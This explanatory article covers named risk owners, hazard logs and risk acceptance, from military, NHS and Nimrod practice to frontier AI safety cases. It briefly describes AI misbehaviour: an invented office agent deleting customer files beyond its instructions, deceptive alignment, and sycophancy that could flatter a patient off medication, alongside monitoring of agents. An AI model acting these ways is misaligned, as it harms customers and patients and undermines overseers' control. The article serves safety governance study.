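# Named risk owners in AI safety cases and deployment approvals

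## What is a risk owner, and where does one appear in a safety case?

A risk owner is the identified person with the duty and authority to manage a given risk. The role comes from safety-critical engineering and corporate risk management. Engineers who work on aircraft, reactors or weapons keep a running record of the ways a system could hurt someone, and list the person accountable for each one. That person stays accountable until the danger is gone or someone with enough authority accepts the remaining risk.

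AI companies have begun to borrow from this practice, unevenly. They focus on frontier models, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Several developers publish a safety framework, a company-wide policy for assessing and managing severe risks. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared these policies with the practices of older industries and found that the policies generally neither built on nor referred to the risk management literature. The vocabulary has since moved closer to that of those industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) presents the safety case, a tool used in aviation and nuclear power, as an "aspirational north star", but notes that it is hard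 to make one as rigorous for AI.

### Hazards, logs and safety cases

A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that could lead to harm, such as a wet floor or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) deleting files nobody asked it to delete. A risk is a possible harm, which engineers describe by how severe it would be and how likely it is. One hazard can carry several risks. For example, the same deletion might waste a customer's afternoon or lead to a lawsuit.

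A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that lowers a risk, such as a confirmation prompt or a rule that two people must approve a change. The residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, and it is almost never zero. The hazard log is a running record with one row for each hazard, listing its owner, safeguards, status and evidence.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, and offer test results as evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, for instance that the tests were at least as hard as the real task and that the testers tried seriously to make the model succeed. Buhl and colleagues add two components: the objectives the system must meet,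 such as a ceiling on the yearly probability of a mass-casualty event, and the scope within which the argument holds. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument is persuasive. Buhl and colleagues also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, though practitioners mostly think they are.

A safety case is written to inform a decision. Usually the developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and it then goes to the people who decide. For AI the decision is often a deployment approval, which lets a model move to staff use or, as a separate step, to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), for example, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as distinct stages with different protections at each.

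The risk owner appears in the hazard log that the argument draws on, not among the four components that Buhl and colleagues list. Their sketch of a safety case for a current model shows why the log matters. In it, an automated monitor flags suspected misuse to "a member of staff", and the developer must prepare a new case once the model's capabilities have grown past a set buffer. The sketch doesn't specify who that staff member is or who has to notice that capabilities have passed the buffer. That is reasonable in an illustration, but in a working system the argument fails if nobody reads the flags, however good the monitor is.

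### The standard definition

The usual definition of a risk owner is a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". It comes from *Risk management* (2009), a vocabulary better known as Guide 73, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO withdrew Guide 73 in November 2023. Its successor, ISO 31073, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), keeps the definition but changes "a risk" to "risk". The older wording suits a hazard log better, because an owner there answers for one particular risk.

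The definition combines accountability and authority, which organisations often separate. The owner has to explain what happened and bear the consequences, and must also be able to act on the risk, for example by spending money, reassigning engineers or holding back a release. A junior analyst who is held accountable without that authority can only send reminders. If a vice-president has the authority but isn't accountable, they can neglect the risk without personal consequences. *Risk owners and control owners*, a Packt training text, recommends choosing a manager or executive close enough to the risk, and senior enough, to provide the budget.

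A "person or entity" could be a department or a whole firm. ISO 31000, ISO's guidelines on applying risk management, is narrower. Under the British edition, BSI's *Risk management* (2018), top management should identify "individuals" who have the accountability and authority. For AI, Campos and colleagues also make the owner a person who is "personally responsible" for a particular risk.

AI developers who adopt the ISO texts also need to take care with the definition of risk, which is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's objectives. Under that definition, a risk owner might do the job well by protecting the company from lawsuits. Buhl and colleagues use risk to mean significant harm to large groups of people, and exclude legal, financial and reputational risks to the developer. A hazard log for a frontier model therefore has to state in each row who could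 be harmed, or the risk owners may manage the wrong risks.

### Four roles

People who talk about "ownership" often run four jobs together.

The risk owner is accountable for the whole risk for as long as it lasts. An action owner is responsible for one specific task, such as a fix or a test, and only until it is done. ISO 31000 does not use the term "action owner", but it says a treatment plan should list those "accountable and responsible for approving and implementing the plan", with dates for starting and completing each action. Engineers may each finish their tasks on time without reducing the risk, because the tasks were the wrong ones, and the risk owner has to notice when this happens.

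A risk acceptor has the authority to decide that a residual risk may be taken. ISO 31073 defines acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk" and adds that accepted risks stay under monitoring and review, so the owner's work continues after signing. The information-security standard ISO/IEC (2022) puts risk owners' approval of the plan and acceptance of the residual risk under separate headings. The independent reviewer checks the safety argument and does not report to the risk owner.

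One person can hold more than one of these jobs. On a small fix, the risk owner may well write the code, which makes them the action owner too. The owner can also be the acceptor when little is at stake. For serious risks, organisations tend to separate these two roles, because the owner has spent months trying to close the risk and the acceptor must be free to refuse it. In American military procurement, for example, under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard, a separate instruction sets who may accept a risk.

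The reviewer should never be the owner. An owner who chose the safeguards already believes in them and will tend to read an ambiguous test result as a pass. The owner also has a launch date to meet. A reviewer without that belief or deadline can ask what result would have counted as a failure. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines include a recent version of this idea. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese news site, says that a second staff member looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent, and the training team has to reply.

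Large companies often arrange these jobs by the "three lines" model. The managers who run an activity form the first line, and they own its risks. Risk specialists form the second line. They set the method, track the risks, and advise and challenge the managers. Internal auditors form the third line and report to the board, so that the managers they audit can't pressure them. Campos and colleagues propose a similar structure for AI developers. Their chief risk officer is accountable for the risk management process but is not a risk owner, because senior managers are likely to give in to deadline pressure if nobody challenges them. They warn that the process can become "purely performative" without regular checks by independent groups. An independent reviewer may be a risk specialist, an internal auditor or someone from outside the company.

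### A person, a post, a committee or a company

A sensible entry in the owner field gives both a person's name and their post, and is updated when either changes. A name lets a worried engineer know whom to call, but people leave, and a log can go on listing someone who has resigned. A post, such as "head of agent products", remains when its holder resigns, but it can be vacant, or its duties can change in a reorganisation without anyone checking which risks it still covers.

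Committees can weigh evidence well, but they are poor at noticing problems between meetings. If a safeguard fails weeks before the next meeting, no single member has the duty to act in the meantime. The Packt textbook *Risk Ownership and Accountability* says to give a risk to an individual, because giving it to a department will "circumvent ownership", though this is professional advice without supporting data. A committee can still properly be the acceptor or advise the acceptor. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group advises company leaders, who approve or reject its recommendations.

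Naming a company identifies which organisation a court or regulator can pursue. This is useful when a model's developer shares a hazard with a downstream deployer, an organisation that builds a product or service on another company's model. But it doesn't identify who inside either firm is responsible for managing the hazard.

### An invented row from a hazard log

The following row and the people in it are fictional. A developer is preparing to release an office agent that tidies shared folders, but during trials the agent sometimes goes beyond its instructions. The fields follow common practice. AcqNotes' *System Safety*, a guide to American defence procurement, describes a record that covers severity, probability, possible safeguards and the risk reduction expected from each. Campos and colleagues suggest a similar register for AI, with the risk owner as its first field.

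| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent deletes customer files that its instructions did not cover |
| Cause | The agent can write to the whole shared drive, and it treats any file untouched for a year as an "old draft" |
| Severity | Serious: the customer permanently loses business records |
| Likelihood | 3 wrongful deletions in 2,000 trial runs |
| Safeguards | In place: the agent asks before it deletes more than ten files. Planned: a folder that keeps every deleted file for 30 days |
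| Risk owner | Helen Marsh, director of office products |
| Action and due date | Piotr Wolski builds the recovery folder by 12 February |
| Status | Open |
| Closing evidence | 6,000 new trial runs without a wrongful deletion; a successful restore of 50 deleted files; the independent reviewer's agreement |

Marsh is the risk owner and Wolski an action owner, but the row also needs an acceptor. Three wrongful deletions in 2,000 runs is a rate of 0.15 per cent. Suppose the improved agent then passes all 6,000 new runs. By a common rule of thumb, no failures in *n* independent runs puts the true rate, with 95 per cent confidence, below about 3/*n*, which here is 1 in 2,000. If customers gave the agent 100,000 such tasks a day, there could still be up to about 50 wrongful deletions daily, and this estimate holds only if the trial tasks resemble what customers really ask for. The recovery folder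 reduces the harm, since a customer who notices a deletion within 30 days gets the file back. The acceptor, who decides whether up to 50 mostly recoverable losses a day is tolerable, should be somebody senior to Marsh, because Marsh wants to ship the product.

If Marsh's name were deleted, the hazard and cause would still be accurate. The severity and likelihood would hold for the moment, but they describe one version of the agent, and nobody would have the duty to repeat the trials for the next version. The planned safeguard would lose the person who could fund it. Wolski would still have his date, but if he moved to another project on 1 February, no one would have to find a replacement and the date would pass. "Open" could mean that work was under way or that everyone had forgotten. A hurried team could settle for 600 runs instead of 6,000 as closing evidence, and it would be nobody's job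 to object before the reviewer saw the result, or to send the reviewer anything at all. The fields would still describe the danger, but nobody would be responsible for making sure that people completed the safety work on time and well enough that the problem did not return.

The row bears on the safety case at the deployment approval. Suppose the developer wants to claim that the agent will not cause customers permanent loss of their records, but the recovery folder, the claim's main support, does not yet exist on the day of the decision. The approver can wait for Wolski, or narrow the scope and release an agent that has no permission to delete. An acceptor could also accept the risk as it stands, in writing. Marsh is responsible for raising these options at the meeting. If her field is blank, the approver may approve the release without anyone having mentioned the files.

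## How do safety-critical industries tie each hazard to a person?

In the invented hazard log, someone senior to Helen Marsh had to accept the risk of wrongful deletions, but the row included no rule for choosing that person. A company that chooses case by case can keep looking until it finds someone willing. Older industries set the rule in advance. The US military ties the acceptor's rank to the size of the risk, England's National Health Service (NHS) requires a clinician on both the seller's and the buyer's side of a software sale, and UK military aviation appoints named officers who can ground aircraft.

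### The American risk matrix

Under MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard from May 2012, every programme keeps a hazard log, called a hazard tracking system, which both the contractor and the government must be able to access. Each entry lists the hazard's safeguards, status and evidence, along with the mishap it could cause. It also records an initial estimate of the risk, the level the programme manager hopes to reach, separate estimates for particular events such as a flight test, and every acceptance of the risk.

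To rate a risk, engineers combine a severity category with a probability level. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. The probability levels run from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. The matrix then gives the level of risk:

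| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth probability level, "eliminated", is only for hazards that no longer exist. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot lower a hazard to that level.

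The department has since amended the standard in a revision called Change 1, which keeps the four levels of risk. Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test centre, applies the levels from the amended text in its rulebook, *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026). Hales (2023) described work on a successor, MIL-STD-882F, and listed formal risk acceptance and hazard tracking among ten elements any replacement would need.

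A separate Department of Defense instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), specifies who may accept each level of risk. A programme manager may accept Medium and Low risks. Serious risks require acceptance at the level of the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes. High risks require acceptance by the component acquisition executive, who heads purchasing for a whole service such as the Navy, or by that official's counterpart for the entire department. A representative of the system's users must formally agree before a Serious or High risk is accepted, and MIL-STD-882E requires this representative to be a peer of the person accepting it. The programme must complete these steps before exposing people, equipment or the environment to the hazard.

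The office that signs for Serious risks is changing. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, reorganised the program executive offices under "portfolio acquisition executives", each a "single accountable official", as Lopez (2026) reported in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*. The Air Force gave all its program executive officers the new title from 4 July 2026 (AFACPO, *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*, 2026). A portfolio acquisition executive must therefore now sign for a Serious risk in an Air Force programme.

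Suppose the Army is testing a driverless supply truck whose brakes can release on a steep slope. The mishap could kill someone, so its severity is catastrophic. The standard requires each programme to write down any numerical definitions it uses. This programme defines "remote" as a chance between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 over a truck's life, and "occasional" as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Engineers first estimate the chance at 1 in 4,000. The matrix rates a remote catastrophe as Serious, so an official at program executive officer level can accept the risk. Cold-weather tests of the same, unmodified truck then raise the estimate to 1 in 500, which makes the hazard occasional and the risk High. The earlier signature no longer covers it, and the Army's acquisition executive must now accept or refuse the risk. For a fleet of 2,000 trucks, the new estimate raises the expected number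 of these mishaps from one half to four.

The same rule gives a programme manager a reason to prefer low estimates. If the engineers could argue that the brake failure was less likely than one in a million, the risk would drop to Medium. The manager, who is also responsible for the programme's cost and schedule, could then accept it without a senior official's signature or the users' agreement. The matrix doesn't correct for optimistic estimates, so someone has to check the evidence behind them. The Arnold centre's rules limit optimism about human reliability. They put the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1, so engineers who rely on a human action as a major safeguard can't rate the mishap as rarer than level C on the centre's scale.

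Engineers assess software separately because they cannot work out the failure rate of new software from past records, as they might for a valve. Instead, they consider how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has. If software controls dangerous hardware, nobody and nothing else can intervene, and a failure could be catastrophic, the programme has to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If the programme leaves any of that work undone, the software's contribution to risk counts as High, and the manager must either pay for the missing work or ask the most senior acceptor to sign without it. Requiring senior approval when evidence is missing is sensible for any system whose failure rate nobody can estimate.

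The standard specifies who accepts a hazard's risk more exactly than who owns the hazard. The compulsory fields in its hazard log don't include a risk owner. A contract can add a fuller version of the log, which has a field for the "action person(s)" and records the risk acceptor's title and organisation, the date, and the location of the signed document. Otherwise the programme manager, an identified government official, in effect owns every hazard in the log. That may work for a truck with a few dozen hazards, but a manager with hundreds will depend on other people to notice when work on one has stalled.

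### A clinician on each side of the sale

The NHS has two standards for health software, such as electronic patient records. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that deploy the software. Both are compulsory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, as NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains. The manufacturer and the deploying organisation must each do their own risk assessment.

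The current edition of DCB0129 dates from June 2018, and NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) lists it as active. Both standards are under review to keep them "up-to-date, practical and aligned" with newer technology, according to NHS England's *DCB0129*. NHS England consulted manufacturers and users on how to improve them until 11 September 2026.

The central figure under DCB0129 is the clinical safety officer, who must be a registered healthcare professional with relevant clinical experience and training in the risks of health software, according to Medilink's *So… Why Do I Need a Clinical Safety Officer?*. A manufacturer can't just give the title to its head of engineering. 8fold Governance's *What is DCB0129?*, a consultancy's guide, adds that the officer helps manage the risks and approves the safety case report and hazard log alongside top management. Both approvals matter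 because the managers with the budget to fix a dangerous screen design may need a nurse or doctor to recognise the danger. However, the officer isn't an independent reviewer, because they also work on the safety case they approve.

When a hospital buys the product, it also receives the manufacturer's hazard log. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to provide a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log good enough for the buyer to make an "informed risk assessment". The hospital then writes its own safety documents. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 clinical safety case report*, a template from a company that sells digital consent forms, shows the usual arrangement. The hospital's clinical safety officer approves a local hazard log and an addendum to the supplier's safety case before the product goes live. The hospital reviews both every year, along with any changes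 to the supplier's documents.

Suppose a prescribing system briefly shows the previous patient's allergies after a doctor opens a new record. The manufacturer logs the hazard, and its engineers blank the screen until the new record has loaded. At one hospital the wireless network is so slow that the screen stays blank for twenty seconds, and doctors start prescribing from memory. The manufacturer would not have found this second hazard in its own tests, but the hospital's officer can, and has to log it and agree a safeguard with the hospital's managers.

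When the supplier hands over the system, the organisation using it also becomes responsible for its safety. NHS's *Guidance on Clinical Safety requirements* states that clinical safety remains the responsibility of both. This only works if the supplier is candid, since a hospital can't assess a weakness that the supplier left out of the log. A yearly review is also slow for a product that changes every few weeks.

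### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and the automatic fire suppression did not cover. BAE Systems, the main contractor for the aircraft's safety case, said the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

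The Ministry of Defence had paid for a safety case to find this kind of danger. BAE Systems drew it up with the ministry's Nimrod project team, and QinetiQ, another defence company, acted as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

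BAE Systems had left the hazard log unfinished, with 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to the review's summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces. Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire around the duct that carried the hot pipes, was both "Open" and "Unclassified" because nobody had assessed it properly.

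At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems misled the project team and QinetiQ into thinking that its work on the safety case was finished and ready to sign off, and both signed it off. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that the ministry accepted the work with little review or challenge, and that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked "some intelligent questions". They could have asked how many hazards were still open. BAE Systems was the safety case's author, the ministry its customer and QinetiQ an adviser, and each could take comfort from the involvement of the other two.

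Haddon-Cave's review criticised ten individuals by name, but assigning blame after an accident does not protect the crew. His speech, published by Judiciary UK as *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, described a ministry distracted by reorganisation and budget cuts between 2000 and 2005, and an underlying failure of "Leadership, Culture and Priorities". Many of his 84 recommendations aimed to clarify responsibility and simplify procedures, and the government accepted almost all of them. The argument for naming individuals in advance was that an officer who knows they are responsible for a hazard has a reason to read the log before the aircraft flies.

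### Duty holders

The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates flying in the UK armed forces, now requires officers called aviation duty holders. Its *RA 1020* sets out their role. The authority published the current version, Issue 13, in November 2024.

There are three levels of duty holder. The head of each service is automatically its senior duty holder and appoints the others by name. Operating duty holders are two-star officers, such as air vice-marshals, and delivery duty holders usually command an air station. The regulator must endorse each appointment based on evidence that the candidate is suitable, including experience of supervising flying. The regulator traces this requirement directly to the Nimrod review. Appointees take a course and formally accept their responsibilities.

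Operating and delivery duty holders are personally and legally accountable for the safe operation of their aircraft. They must keep the risk to life tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British safety law means further reductions would cost far more than they were worth. If a duty holder can't demonstrate this, routine flying should stop. An operating duty holder also owns the safety case for each type of aircraft and must convene a group at least once a year to challenge its argument and evidence.

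This arrangement combines the roles of risk owner and risk acceptor, which the Americans separate for larger risks. Duty holders ultimately decide for themselves how much risk to accept, so a commander who wants aircraft in the air may pressure them. The rules therefore place duty holders in a separate chain that runs alongside the ordinary chain of command up to the Secretary of State for Defence, and they bar ordinary commanders from directing or trying to influence duty holders' safety decisions. Under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA1022 Issue 6*, each operating duty holder also appoints an experienced aviator to give "independent specialist operator support". The adviser's independence is limited because the duty holder makes the appointment.

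Disagreements must be recorded. If a duty holder objects to a cut that would make flying less safe and budget planners overrule the objection, a named officer of at least two-star rank should own that decision, but nobody can oblige the duty holder to accept the extra risk. On operations, a commander may send aircraft beyond the duty holder's limits, but the commander then accepts the risk and must be ready to justify it. The regulator considers 72 hours the longest reasonable period for this, except in the most exceptional circumstances. A serious dispute can go up to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces.

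The Military Aviation Authority has had trouble giving duty holders authority to match their accountability. Its *Notification of Authorized Amendment (MAA-NAA-15/26)* (2015) shifted the emphasis away from airworthiness and maintenance because duty holders had "no authority over the standards" of that work. Issue 13 makes them responsible for maintenance again, but only for oversight where an accredited organisation does the work. It also says that operating duty holders should have "all the levers necessary" to manage risk to life, which would include the money to repair an aircraft as well as the power to ground it.

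The idea has spread beyond aviation. DE&S buys and supports equipment for the UK armed forces. Its *S&EP Leaflet 09 2015* (2024) uses the same three levels wherever an activity poses a credible risk to life, with the DE&S chief executive as the senior duty holder.

### Signing, closing and handing over

All three systems match authority to risk, but only the American one uses a table that an outsider could check. The table allows local variation. At the Arnold test centre, for example, the centre's commander accepts High risks, and the higher safety offices are told within five working days. The commander of a group or division accepts Serious risks, and a squadron commander accepts the rest. In British military aviation, an officer who can't make a risk tolerable has the right to go directly to the duty holder above. The NHS relies more on clinical qualifications than on rank, and the seniority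 comes from top management's approval.

Each system also requires a written signature. In the American system, an acceptance is valid only for one configuration of the equipment, used in a stated way, as slides from the National Defense Industrial Association explain, and the acceptor has to decide again if the risk increases. The Arnold centre also reviews High risks every year, Serious ones every two years and lesser ones every three, as well as after any modification. The Air Force's Life Cycle Management Center keeps a central database of the High and Serious risks that senior officials have accepted, without which each program executive would see only the risks sent to them. It also has a designated contact for cases where staff aren't sure who should sign (AFLCMC, 2023).

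Nimrod's hazard log was weakest in its criterion for closing a hazard. Under MIL-STD-882E, the programme must verify that each chosen safeguard is in place, validate that it works, and record the evidence in the log. That evidence can come from analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. Someone must accept any hazard that remains after this, and its entry stays in the log for the life of the system, as do entries for hazards found in service. UK duty holders must keep each risk as low as practicable, and a risk that met this standard last year may no longer meet it once a better safeguard becomes affordable. In the NHS, the decisive step is approving the local safety case before the product goes live.

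Owners also leave, and military officers change posts every few years. The most demanding rule is the British one, which requires a review of an aircraft's whole safety case, including matters such as training and personnel, whenever responsibility for the case passes from one person to another. The first handover comes when a new aircraft enters service and the case moves from the official who ran the purchase to the operating duty holder. Before then, the duty holder has representatives on the programme's board and can formally object to a design decision while there is still time to change it. A review at each handover is expensive, but it forces the new owner to learn what the old one was worried about, which changing the name in the log would not do.

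American practice relies more on the record. The log records every change to a row and identifies whoever accepted the risk by title, so the office remains responsible for the decision after its holder leaves. If the contract includes a safety plan, the contractor must state how it will notify the government before replacing key safety staff. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* proposes keeping programme leaders in their jobs longer. NHS guidance covers handover between organisations more than handover between people, although Concentric's template refers to a file with the named officer's credentials, which a hospital would have to update when that officer left.

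### The charge of paperwork

Critics of these systems say that they produce documents instead of safety. Haddon-Cave, one of the harshest, said the outsourced Nimrod safety case yielded "a large amount of paper" that declared the aircraft safe when it wasn't. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a consultancy's article on the review, describes a military culture in which people could record risks in a safety case and feel they had dealt with them. Duty holding also involves paperwork (terms of reference, an argument for each candidate's suitability and a risk register) and at least two annual meetings.

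Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that would be succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown", meaning written by the people who operate the system. Risktec agreed that safety cases are worthless unless safety is part of engineering and operations, but noted that the military had introduced them only in 2002 and that other industries had needed time to learn to use them well. Medilink similarly says that the clinical safety officer's role "is not intended to be nominal or retrospective".

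Nimrod itself is a better defence of the hazard log, because the log, despite its faults, listed H73 as open and unclassified about two years before the fire. Anyone who had read that entry, understood it and had the power to ground the aircraft could have acted. Longer or tidier paperwork would have added little, but a duty holder who had been shown H73 would have had to get it assessed, stop routine flying, or answer personally for continuing.

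This is a better defence of the log than of the duty holder. An officer can sign without reading, just as the project team and QinetiQ accepted BAE Systems' work without much challenge, and a formal letter of appointment won't prevent that. The duty holder differs in being personally exposed and having the power to refuse, but both matter only if officers use that power. RA 1020 sets out when they should stop flying, but not how often they have. A record of refusals and of hazards closed on time would answer the critics better than signatures would.

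## Can the hazards of a general-purpose model be divided among owners?

Army engineers can list the hazards of a driverless truck because they know what the truck is for and where it will drive. The developer of a general-purpose model knows far less about how people will use it, and doesn't fully understand how it works. Researchers disagree about whether hazard logs and risk owners can still work for such a system.

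### The case for borrowing the practice

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers should adopt the safety-engineering methods behind safety cases. These include hazard logs and a risk owner who decides whether to accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it. AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan think this justification holds only if developers use these methods too. The work should begin with the model's design and continue until the developer retires the model. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence.

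One worked example of a safety case starts from the claim that a system will not have a catastrophic impact, then considers two dangers separately. The first is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing a different goal. A developer could name an owner for each today, even without knowing how likely deceptive alignment is, because the owner would be responsible for finding out. The American military's rule that missing software analysis counts as a High risk is a precedent for managing a risk before it has been analyzed.

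Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases would mean much, because nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to argue convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects reviewers under pressure to keep going to fall back on unprincipled judgements, so that companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The essay is about using safety cases to slow AI development, but a risk owner's signature could become the same kind of stamp. Assigning an owner early therefore helps only if missing evidence counts against release.

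AI risk owners also lack agreed limits on acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds describe what a model could do but not how likely anyone is to be hurt.

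Even a numerical limit might not help with the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of human extinction appears infinite, and suggest the British test of reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable". But under that test, no safeguard is too expensive if the harm is infinite. A risk owner can manage such a risk, but it would be unreasonable to let one employee accept it.

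### Where general-purpose models differ

Long (2026) writes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers normally argue that a system is safe for its intended use in stated conditions, usually without considering deliberate attack. A public chatbot has no such stated conditions. Ziosi and colleagues consider methods for anticipating misuse to be immature, partly because a model's capabilities depend on prompts and tools that other people add later.

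A developer can avoid much of this problem by listing harms instead of uses. Someone can own the hazard that a model helps a novice make a pathogen without predicting which conversation will lead to it. Buhl and colleagues likewise allow a safety case to cover widespread, open-ended use. Listing harms works best for catastrophes that require a few unusual capabilities, because testers can look for those capabilities. It works less well for harms like emotional dependence on a chatbot, which can grow out of thousands of ordinary conversations.

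New behaviours may also emerge as developers train larger models, so the log for one model may lack a row for a hazard that appears in its successor. A developer can't assign an owner to a missing row, but it can put someone in charge of looking for new behaviours and keep rows for suspected ones that it can't measure. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) recommend tracking important risks even before anyone can measure them in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. The log can list a risk's likelihood as unknown if someone is required to keep working on it.

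Frequent updates are a more practical difficulty. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled a generic developer whose own engineers use an AI coding agent. When the developer upgrades the model, the agent's behaviour can change overnight while the monitoring settings still suit the old version. They derive a rule that the developer must detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can cover.

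A risk owner could apply that rule if every upgrade triggered a review. In the American military system, a risk acceptance already covers only one configuration of the equipment. But a developer with 50 hazards and monthly updates would face 600 reviews a year. To do fewer, it would have to decide which hazards each update might affect, and a mistake could leave a dangerous change unreviewed.

The system boundary, the line between what a safety argument covers and the surrounding world, is harder to settle. Long explains that engineers who draw it too tightly leave some risks unaddressed, while those who draw it too widely have to deal with risks they can't control. Carlucci and colleagues kept their analysis manageable by drawing the boundary around the developer, which left harms to society mostly outside it. But a hazard log with the same boundary might list the theft of a model as a loss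 to the company and omit the people the thief could hurt.

Downstream deployers also control some of the risk. A deployer might connect the model to a payroll database or remove a confirmation step. Ziosi and colleagues warn of "blind spots at integration points", where one company's system connects to another's. Frontier AI has no standard way to list who is responsible at these points, whereas the NHS requires a handover from manufacturer to hospital.

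Barrett and colleagues sensibly propose that an organisation should take on a task if it has the information and capability to act constructively, or substantially more of either than others in the supply chain. A travel agency can't test its booking assistant's knowledge of pathogens, so the model's developer should. The agency should decide how much the assistant may charge to a customer's card.

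The rule gives less guidance when each side has half the information. Suppose the developer knows that the model misreads double negatives, and the agency knows that its customers often write them. Each could reasonably think the other is better placed to act. They need a risk owner on each side and a written agreement about which of them watches for this problem.

Dividing hazards among owners fails when agents from companies that have no contract with each other interact. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) warns of failures "that no single organisation's controls can reach". A risk owner can limit what their own company's agents do but has no authority over another company's agents.

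### Four ways to divide the hazards

A developer could assign owners by risk domain, model, safeguard or safety-case claim. In a hypothetical incident, a customer uses an agent to break into a laboratory supplier's ordering system and obtain a dangerous pathogen.

| Basis of ownership | Who would own the incident? | What falls between owners? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | The biological owner or the cyber owner, and each may leave it to the other | Harms that cross domains or belong to none |
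| Model | The owner of the model behind the agent | Risk that builds up over several releases, or when models interact |
| Safeguard | The owners of the request filter, the activity monitor and the account checks, each for one part | Hazards with no safeguard, and whether the safeguards are enough together |
| Claim | The owner of the claim that the model can't help a novice obtain a pathogen | Interactions between claims, and harms that the safety case doesn't cover |

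Dividing hazards by domain, such as biological, cyber and loss of control, suits the available expertise. A biologist, for example, can tell whether a test of biological knowledge was hard enough. But a safeguard in one domain can create a risk in another. Feakins and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it less likely to help with weapons but may also make it more sycophantic. In their example, the risk owner may accept the extra sycophancy. If that person is responsible only for weapons, the owner of the sycophancy risk should also have to agree, because the change could harm, say, a patient whom the model flatters into stopping their medication.

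An owner for each model has a clear moment to act, because somebody has to approve the release. However, many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the difference from a baseline such as the company's previous model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in absolute risk. If ten owners each approve a release that adds 10 per cent to the risk of the one before, the total grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, without anyone having approved an increase of that size.

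Ownership by safeguard gives each filter or monitor an engineer who understands it, but that engineer may keep the safeguard running perfectly while colleagues weaken the policy it enforces. In the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues studied, developers describe access controls and sandboxes (restricted environments in which an agent runs) but don't specify who writes the policies behind them. The developers may have such people without disclosing it. A hazard with no safeguard would have no owner under this arrangement, even though it may need one most.

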